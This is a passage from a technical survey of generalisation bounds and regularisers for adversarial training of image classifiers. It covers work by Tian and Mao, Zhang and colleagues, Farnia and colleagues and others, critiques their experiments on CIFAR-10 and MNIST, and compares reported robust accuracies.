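To test the role of expansiveness, Tian and Mao replaced the sign function in PGM with $\tanh(\gamma x)$, which approaches the sign function as $\gamma$ grows. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using ten attack steps of size 2/255 and a radius of 8/255, with $\gamma$ between 1 and $10^5$. The generalisation gap shrank as $\gamma$ fell. Test error under attack rose after the first learning-rate cut at $\gamma=10^5$ but not at $\gamma=10$. SVHN and CIFAR-100 showed similar trends.

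One family of attacks maximises the linearised loss within an $\ell_p$ ball at each step, using the normalised gradient at $p=2$ and its sign at $p=\infty$. In experiments, nearly all the attacks with $p\ge1.3$ produced generalisation gaps above 30 percentage points, while models trained with the $p=1$ attack generalised well. If each of the $k$ gradient entries has magnitude at least $u$, the Lipschitz constant of the direction function is at least $1/(uk^{1/p})$. This lower bound rises 3,072-fold from $p=1$ to $p=\infty$ on CIFAR-10.

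Both experiments change the attack's strength along with its expansiveness. For a gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 entries, a tanh step with $\gamma=10$ is about 18% as long as a sign step. At $p=1$, each step changes a single pixel value, so ten steps alter at most ten of the 3,072 values, each by no more than 8/255. Training on such an attack is close to ordinary training, so it would produce a small gap even if expansiveness had no effect.

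Tian and Mao also scaled the step sizes to give every $\ell_p$ ball the same volume, which offsets most of the difference that the theory predicts. The lower bound on one step's sensitivity then rises by a factor of only about 2.7 between $p=1$ and $p=\infty$. A cleaner test would compare attacks that raise the training loss equally.

Tian and Mao report that the models trained on smoother attacks remained vulnerable to sign-based PGM even on their training images, so a smaller gap under the training attack did not make them more robust. The experiments also measured error rates on ReLU networks, whereas the theorem requires a Lipschitz loss with a smooth weight gradient.

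### Two-layer networks and early stopping

Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, obtain a bound without following the attack's location. They study binary classification with the logistic loss and a network of $m$ hidden units,

$$f_W(x)=\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\,\phi(\langle w_s,x\rangle),\qquad |a_s|=\frac1{\sqrt m}.$$

Training changes only the hidden weights $W$. The activation has Lipschitz constant 1, its slope has Lipschitz constant $H$, and attacked inputs have length at most $B$. The attacker can choose from any set of perturbations. Let $\beta$ now denote the attack's precision, meaning that the loss it achieves is within $\beta$ of the maximum.

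A wide network's output is nearly linear in its hidden weights, so the logistic loss at any fixed input is nearly convex. The maximum over perturbations preserves this property. To see why, take the perturbation found for weights $W$ and evaluate another set of weights $W'$ on it. The worst-case loss at $W'$ is at least the loss at that point, which gives

$$h(W')\ge h(W)+\langle\nabla h(W),W'-W\rangle-\beta-\frac{HB^2}{2\sqrt m}\|W'-W\|^2 .$$

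Here $h$ is the loss the attack achieves, and $\nabla h$ is the weight gradient with the perturbation held fixed. As in the worst-case PAC-Bayes bound, the location of the perturbation does not matter.

The weight gradient is never longer than $B$. After $T$ steps of full gradient descent, the distance between the weights trained on $S$ and $S'$ is therefore

$$D_T=\mathcal O\Big(B\nu\sqrt T+\frac{B\nu T}{n}+\sqrt{\beta\nu T}\Big),\qquad\text{provided}\quad T+1\le\frac{\sqrt m}{HB^2\nu} .$$

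This condition keeps the accumulated departure from convexity small. It requires either a wide network or early stopping. With $\beta=0$, the rate matches that of Xing and colleagues, but the problem here is non-convex.

The expected gap is at most $BD_T$. The logistic loss gives a stronger bound because its slope never exceeds the loss itself. If $BD_T$ is below 1, the expected robust test loss is at most the expected robust training loss divided by $1-BD_T$. So when training is stable and the expected robust training loss is small, the expected robust test loss is also small.

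To bound the training loss, Zhang and colleagues assume that some robust network lies near the initial weights. With step sizes of order $1/(B^2\sqrt T)$, the best expected robust test loss during training then approaches zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The theorem allows $T$ to grow up to order $n^2$, which gives a rate of $1/n$. However, the width must grow in proportion to $T$, and $\beta$ must be at most of order $1/\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, reaching the $1/n$ rate with 50,000 images requires 2.5 billion steps, a similar number of hidden units and an attack precision of 0.00002, and running PGM does not certify that the attack has reached that precision.

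The term $B\nu\sqrt T$ comes from the kinks in the worst-case loss. Zhang and colleagues remove it by minimising a smoothed version of the loss called the Moreau envelope. Its value at $W$ is the minimum, over all weights $U$, of the training loss at $U$ plus $\|U-W\|^2/(2\mu)$. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) had already used this smoothing for general losses. The smoothing requires more computation, because every update involves solving another adversarial training problem.

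### What the bounds assume about gradients

All four results replace $\kappa$ with upper limits on gradients or their rates of change. A lower limit matters again only for obtaining a finite $q_0$ for an attack that normalises the gradient. The table lists the conditions and the part of each bound that the attack adds, omitting constants.

| Work | Training problem | Conditions on gradients | Effect of the attack on the gap bound |
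|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Convex loss | Weight gradient at most $\Lambda_w$ | Adds $\Lambda_w^2\nu\sqrt T$ |
| Xiao and colleagues | Convex loss (main result) | Weight gradient at most $\Lambda_w$, changing at rates of at most $H_w$ and $H_x$ | Adds $\varepsilon H_x\Lambda_w\nu T$ |
| Tian and Mao | General loss, any attack | The same, and input gradient at most $\Lambda_x$ | Raises the growth rate per step by $\nu H_xq_c(\pi)$ and adds terms for the evaluation attack |
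| Zhang and colleagues | Two-layer network, logistic loss | Smooth activation and bounded inputs, which keep the weight gradient below $B$ | Adds $B^2\nu\sqrt T+B\sqrt{\beta\nu T}$ |

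## Measured gaps, and regularisers built on the bounds

If spectral norms and margins determine how well adversarial training generalises, networks with larger bounds should have larger generalisation gaps, and a training method that limits the norms should narrow those gaps. Researchers can test both predictions by comparing networks, even though the bounds are far above 1. But a training method can work for reasons unrelated to the bound that inspired it, so its success is weaker evidence for the bound than it may seem.

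### Bounds and gaps on the same networks

Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 weight layers, on three image datasets, with and without adversarial training. One of the datasets was CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They evaluated the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues for the ordinarily trained networks and their own worst-case bound, which does not include $\kappa$, for the adversarially trained ones.

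| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after ordinary training (points) | 1.13 | 9.21 | 23.61 |
| Bound without an attack | $1.33\times10^4$ | $1.34\times10^9$ | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
| Gap under attack after adversarial training (points) | 9.67 | 51.41 | 78.82 |
| Worst-case bound | $3.23\times10^4$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

They list the FGM bound as "NA" for all three datasets. Evaluating it would require knowing $\kappa$, and VGG networks normally use ReLU, which the theorem excludes.

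The values are too large to guarantee anything. With the same weights and margin, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network would need about $2\times10^{26}$ training images to bring its bound down to 1.

The order of the measured gaps partly agrees with the theory. On each dataset, the gap and the bound are both larger under adversarial training than under standard training. For each kind of training, both rise from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. The attack itself adds little to the bound, so the increase under adversarial training must come from the weights and the margins, as Xiao and colleagues suggest.

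The sizes of the gaps and bounds agree much less well. On MNIST, adversarial training multiplies the gap by 8.6 and the bound by 2.4, while on CIFAR-100 it multiplies the gap by 3.3 and the bound by 49. The adversarially trained MNIST network and the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network have almost the same gap, but the second network's bound is 41,000 times larger. The ordering also fails in one comparison between datasets. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has more than twice the gap of the ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 network, but its bound is nearly six times smaller.

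Three datasets would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. They also differ in difficulty, and anything that grows with difficulty, such as the number of steps needed to fit the training set, would put them in the same order. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, which could widen its gap regardless of the norms. A developer would want to know which of several networks trained on the same data will generalise best, but the table's only comparison of that kind is between ordinary and adversarial training.

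### Which measures track the gap

Xu and Zhang summarise studies that compare many candidate measures with the robust generalisation gap. In one of these studies, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that no single measure estimates robust generalisation perfectly. Measures based on margins and smoothness often had strong negative correlations with the gap. Xu and Zhang take this to mean that, past some threshold, networks with larger margins or greater smoothness may generalise worse. On that reading, the gap moves in the opposite direction to the norm-based bounds, which shrink as the margin grows and the norms fall.

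Differences in how well networks fit their training sets could produce such a correlation. A network that fits its attacked training images well has large margins on them. If test accuracy barely changes from network to network, as among the *PRBench* networks, it also has a large gap. The bounds allow for this in principle, because they add the complexity term to the training error, but a correlation between one measure and the gap does not separate the complexity term from the training error.

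Flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change, does no better. Xu and Zhang cite work in which it correlated poorly with robust generalisation, and in which sharper minima sometimes had smaller gaps. They propose a measure that combines flatness with the size of the weights. In a PAC-Bayes bound, Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in layer $k$ has two costs. It adds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it raises the attacked training loss by an amount that depends on the loss's curvature. With a free parameter $a$ from the bound, the total for one layer is

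$$\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2a\sigma_k^2}+\operatorname{Tr}(H_k)\,\sigma_k^2,$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to that layer's weights. The best $\sigma_k$ makes the two costs equal, and the total is then $\sqrt{2/a}\,\|W_k\|_F\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(H_k)}$. Adding up the layers and dropping the constant gives the weight-curvature index:

$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\|W_k\|_F\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(H_k)} .$$

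The index uses the curvature of the trained network's own loss, whereas the spectral bounds use the worst case over all inputs and directions. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and halving another's leaves the index unchanged, because when a layer's weights grow by some factor, the curvature with respect to those weights falls by the square of that factor.

Xu and Zhang report a strong correlation between the index and robust generalisation during adversarial training, and they use the index to adjust the learning rate. Correlation within a training run is weaker evidence than correlation across separately trained networks, because any quantity that keeps growing will correlate with the robust generalisation gap once robust overfitting begins.

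The index is also not a bound on the gap. Its derivation drops the term comparing the trained network with its noisy copies on new data, assuming that this term varies with the corresponding training term. In the proof of Neyshabur and colleagues, the margin controls that comparison. The derivation also expands the attacked loss to second order, which can fail where the attack's maximum creates kinks.

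### PAC-Bayes bounds below 1

A PAC-Bayes bound can be much smaller if one measures how much noise a network tolerates instead of deriving it from norms. Xiao and colleagues cite Mustafa and colleagues' *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for models under adversarial corruptions* (2023) as an example for stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random. With the sharper constant from the proof of the PAC-Bayes inequality, the average worst-case error of the noisy networks on new data exceeds their average on the training set by at most

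$$\sqrt{\frac{KL+\ln(2n/\eta)}{2(n-1)}} .$$

For 50,000 images and $\eta=0.01$, this is below 0.1 if the divergence $KL$ is below about 980. In the example network, with five layers of width 100, the noise that the norm-based proof allows gives a divergence of $2\times10^{12}$. If measurements showed that the network could tolerate noise as large as its typical weight, the divergence would fall to 25,000, but the bound would still add 0.5 to the training error.

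The remaining penalty comes from centring the prior at zero, far from the trained weights. One can instead centre it at the random initial weights, or at weights trained on a separate part of the data, and fit a noise level for each weight. The resulting guarantee still covers only the stochastic network, and attacks can underestimate its training term.

### Limiting the spectral norms during training

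Farnia and colleagues turned their bounds into a regulariser by capping the spectral norm of every layer at a chosen limit $b$. They replace each weight matrix by

$$W_{\mathrm{SN}}=\frac{W}{\max(1,\ \|W\|_2/b)}.$$

Miyato and colleagues' earlier version of spectral normalisation set every norm to exactly $b$. Farnia and colleagues found that training was faster with the looser constraint.

They estimate the norm by power iteration, which starts with a random vector $u$. Each round multiplies $u$ by $W$ and rescales the result to length 1 to get $v$, then multiplies $v$ by $W^\top$. The length of this second product is the estimate, and rescaling the product to length 1 gives the next $u$. Each round turns $u$ further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. For the matrix with 3 and −4 on its diagonal, starting from the direction $(1,1)$, the first three estimates are 3.67, 3.87 and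 3.95, approaching the true norm of 4 from below. The weights change little between training steps, so Farnia and colleagues keep $u$ and run only one round per step.

Convolutional layers need more care, because the norm of the convolution can be much larger than the norm of its kernel. For example, the one-dimensional kernel $(1,1,1)$ adds up three neighbouring values. As a matrix with one row, it has norm $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. But the convolution turns a long signal of ones into threes (ignoring the ends), which stretches it by a factor of 3. Each input value contributes to three outputs, and the kernel's norm reflects only one of them. For a $k\times k$ kernel that moves one pixel at a time, the convolution's norm can be up to $k$ times the kernel's.

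Miyato and colleagues normalised the kernel. When Farnia and colleagues applied that method to AlexNet with a limit of 1.6 on each layer's norm, the two convolutions had norms of 7.72 and 7.45, so the product of the layers' norms was about 22 times what the limit was meant to allow. Farnia and colleagues instead run power iteration on the whole convolution. They don't need to build its matrix $W$, because deep learning software already has operations that multiply by $W$ and by $W^\top$ and account for stride and padding. With PGM training, their method gave 92% accuracy on the training set and 60% on validation images, compared with 100% and 55% when they normalised only the kernels.

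### The experiments of 2018

Farnia and colleagues tested the regulariser on 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, of which 10 used ordinary training. In the other 32, test accuracy under the training attack rose in 27 and stayed the same, to the nearest percentage point, in 5. The absence of any decline is less surprising given that they chose $b$ by validation accuracy from four to six options, which included no limit at all.

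The table gives accuracies under the attack used in training. PGM and FGM are the Euclidean versions.

| Network and data | Attack | Train / test without limit (%) | Train / test with limit (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | FGM | 98 / 54 | 93 / 63 | 44 → 30 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | PGM | 99 / 50 | 92 / 62 | 49 → 30 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | WRM | 100 / 61 | 76 / 65 | 39 → 11 |
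| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | PGM | 99 / 49 | 100 / 55 | 50 → 45 |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | FGM | 88 / 88 | 100 / 96 | 0 → 4 |

A smaller gap does not always mean a better network. For AlexNet with WRM training, the gap shrank by 28 points, but 24 of those came from a worse fit to the training set. The ResNet gained six points on the test set while still fitting its training set completely. On MNIST, the limit raised both training and test accuracy but widened the gap. It seems to have made the network easier to train, which a generalisation bound does not explain.

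Experiments with random labels provide better evidence that the limit reduces a network's capacity to memorise. Under adversarial training, the limit made AlexNet much harder to fit to random labels, at settings that kept or improved test accuracy on the true labels. This supports the general idea behind norm-based bounds, but not their particular form. Farnia and colleagues report that normalisation tightened the bounds by a factor of about $10^5$ for FGM and PGM training and $10^2$ for ordinary training, but AlexNet's gap after ordinary training was 21 points with or without the limit.

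They also compared the method with three standard regularisers on AlexNet with PGM training. The accuracies are for validation images.

| Regulariser | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| Dropout | 99 | 52 | 47 |
| Batch normalisation | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| Weight decay | 84 | 55 | 29 |
| Spectral normalisation | 92 | 60 | 32 |

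Dropout switches off random units during training, batch normalisation standardises the inputs of each layer, and weight decay penalises large weights. Weight decay gave the smallest gap, but spectral normalisation gave the best accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours spectral normalisation, because its limit was tuned, while results for dropout and weight decay are reported at only one setting each.

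All the robustness tests used FGM, 15-step PGM or WRM. Farnia and colleagues left other attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, to later work, and AutoAttack did not yet exist. The rise from 54% to 63% under FGM is therefore weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. For AlexNet, they tested the trained networks against all three attacks and found that adversarial training and the limit together gave better robustness than either alone. The limit added little running time where the attack already took up most of it, such as 5% for AlexNet with PGM.

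### Regularising the confusion matrix

Average accuracy can hide a class on which the network almost always fails. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) starts from a matrix $C$ whose off-diagonal entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of class $j$'s attacked images that the network assigns to class $i$. The diagonal is zero, so each column sums to one class's error rate, and the largest column sum is the worst class's error rate.

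The paper extends the worst-case bound without $\kappa$ to this quantity. With $K$ classes, $n_{\min}$ training images in the smallest class, and $\hat C_\gamma$ for the matrix on the training set at margin $\gamma$, the bound has the form

$$\text{worst-class error}\le\nu\,\|\hat C_\gamma\|_2+\mathcal O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2K}{(n_{\min}-8K)\,\gamma^2}\Big[(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi+\ln\frac{d\,n_{\min}}{\eta}\Big]}\right).$$

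The constant $\nu$ converts a spectral norm into a largest column sum, and is at most $\sqrt K$. The conversion loses most when errors are uneven across classes, which is the case the method is meant to address. If a ten-class network fails on only one class and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine, with 0.1 in each entry, the worst-class error is 0.9 and the spectral norm is 0.3, so $\nu$ has to be 3. The paper presents as evidence that the conversion loses little the fact that $\nu$ never exceeded 1.16 in a million random ten-class matrices, but random matrices tend to have similar column sums.

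For CIFAR-10, the new denominator makes the complexity term about ten times as large as in the bound for the average error, even at $\nu=1$. For CIFAR-100 there is no bound, because 500 images per class minus $8\times100$ is negative.

The regulariser reduces the first term, $\|\hat C_\gamma\|_2$. This norm depends on error counts, which give no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth loss instead. If $a$ and $b$ are the leading left and right singular vectors of the matrix, its spectral norm changes at rate $a_ib_j$ when the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ changes. Training therefore adds the loss on class $j$'s images that the network confuses with class $i$, weighted by $a_ib_j$ so that the confusions that contribute most to the norm get the most weight.

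The paper tests the method with AutoAttack, using perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. It starts from wide residual networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images, or with TRADES plus AWP, which also perturbs the weights adversarially. FAAL, a rival method, reweights the classes.

| Starting network, CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-class accuracy (%) |
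|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 52.51 | 23.20 |
| TRADES | FAAL, best version | 52.45 | 35.40 |
| TRADES | Confusion matrix, $\gamma=0$ | 53.46 | 36.30 |
| TRADES with AWP | None | 56.18 | 25.80 |
| TRADES with AWP | FAAL, best version | 53.93 | 37.00 |
| TRADES with AWP | Confusion matrix, $\gamma=0$ | 54.65 | 37.00 |

Two epochs of fine-tuning greatly improve accuracy on the worst class, though with AWP the average falls by 1.5 points. FAAL achieves nearly the same worst-class accuracy without this bound. For smaller networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy rises from 1% to between 3% and 4%, although the bound is undefined for that dataset. The regulariser acts on the training term, not on the norms in $\Phi$, so its success does not show whether $\Phi$ explains the gap.

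### Regularising the correlations between weights

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, return to the complexity term. The earlier proofs add independent noise to every weight, and this one allows the noise to be correlated. Let $R_l$ be the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$. The numerator of the new bound contains $-\sum_l\ln\det R_l$ and multiplies $\Phi$ by

$$\Big(\sum_l\|R_l^c\|_2^{1/2}+\|R_l^r\|_2^{1/2}\Big)^2,$$

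where $R_l^c$ and $R_l^r$ describe the correlations between the columns and between the rows of the noise matrix. Jin and colleagues conclude that training should raise the determinant and lower the norms.

This does not follow from the bound, because the noise is chosen in the proof and is not a property of the network. A correlation matrix has determinant at most 1, with equality only when nothing is correlated. If each layer is $h$ by $h$ and every weight has noise of the same variance, every diagonal entry of $R_l^c$ and $R_l^r$ is $h$, so their norms are at least $h$, which is their value for independent noise. For any given weights, independent noise therefore makes both parts of the bound as small as possible, and we can choose it for every network under the PAC-Bayes inequality. Changing how a network's weights are correlated can improve the best version of this bound only by changing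 the weight norms, the margins or the training error.

Jin and colleagues instead base the noise on the network, using the Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as the mean of a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. They approximate this inverse by a product of two factors and keep the one that depends on the layer's inputs. After rescaling its diagonal to 1, they penalise the sum of its squared entries, for both clean and attacked images. They do this only for the last layer, to save time. The penalty discourages dependence between the features from which the network computes its scores, which may be useful however it relates to the bound.

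In a test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the effect depended on the strength of the penalty. The gap is the difference between training and test accuracy under 20-step PGM.

| Penalty strength | Training accuracy, PGM (%) | Test accuracy, PGM (%) | Gap (points) | Test accuracy, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
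| 0.2 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 | 46.7 |

At a penalty strength of 0.1, most of the reduction in the gap comes from better test accuracy. At 0.3 the gap is smallest, but two thirds of the reduction comes from a worse fit to the training set, and accuracy under AutoAttack is lower than without the penalty. Part of the improvement under PGM therefore doesn't carry over to stronger attacks. The AutoAttack differences are also small, given that sampling alone gives each accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a standard error of about half a point.

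Results with other training methods are similar. Adding the penalty to TRADES on a wide residual network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.7% to 54.1%. Adding it to TRADES with AWP raised accuracy under PGM by 1.5 points but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 55.9%. The penalty made training about 20% slower.

### Robust accuracy in recent work

The accuracies in these two papers roughly indicate current robustness on CIFAR-10, although neither surveys the best results. For perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, a wide residual network trained with a million additional images from a generative model reaches 61.0% under AutoAttack. Jin and colleagues' penalty raises this to 61.4%. A larger network trained with the same number of generated images reaches 63.3%, so it still misclassifies more than a third of the test images under this attack.

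For Euclidean attacks, the paper on confusion matrices reports about 85% with 50 million generated images. The 62% that Farnia and colleagues reached in 2018 is not comparable, because their attack radius was 5% of the average input length, whereas the newer radius of 128/255 is about 2% of the length of a mid-grey image.

The generated images seem to matter more than either regulariser. Of the CIFAR-10 methods Jin and colleagues list that don't use generated images, the best reaches 57.2%, with a larger network than the one that reaches 61.0%. All the bounds shrink as the training set grows, which matches the direction of this effect. Strictly, though, the bounds require training and test images to come from the same source, which is not true of generated images.
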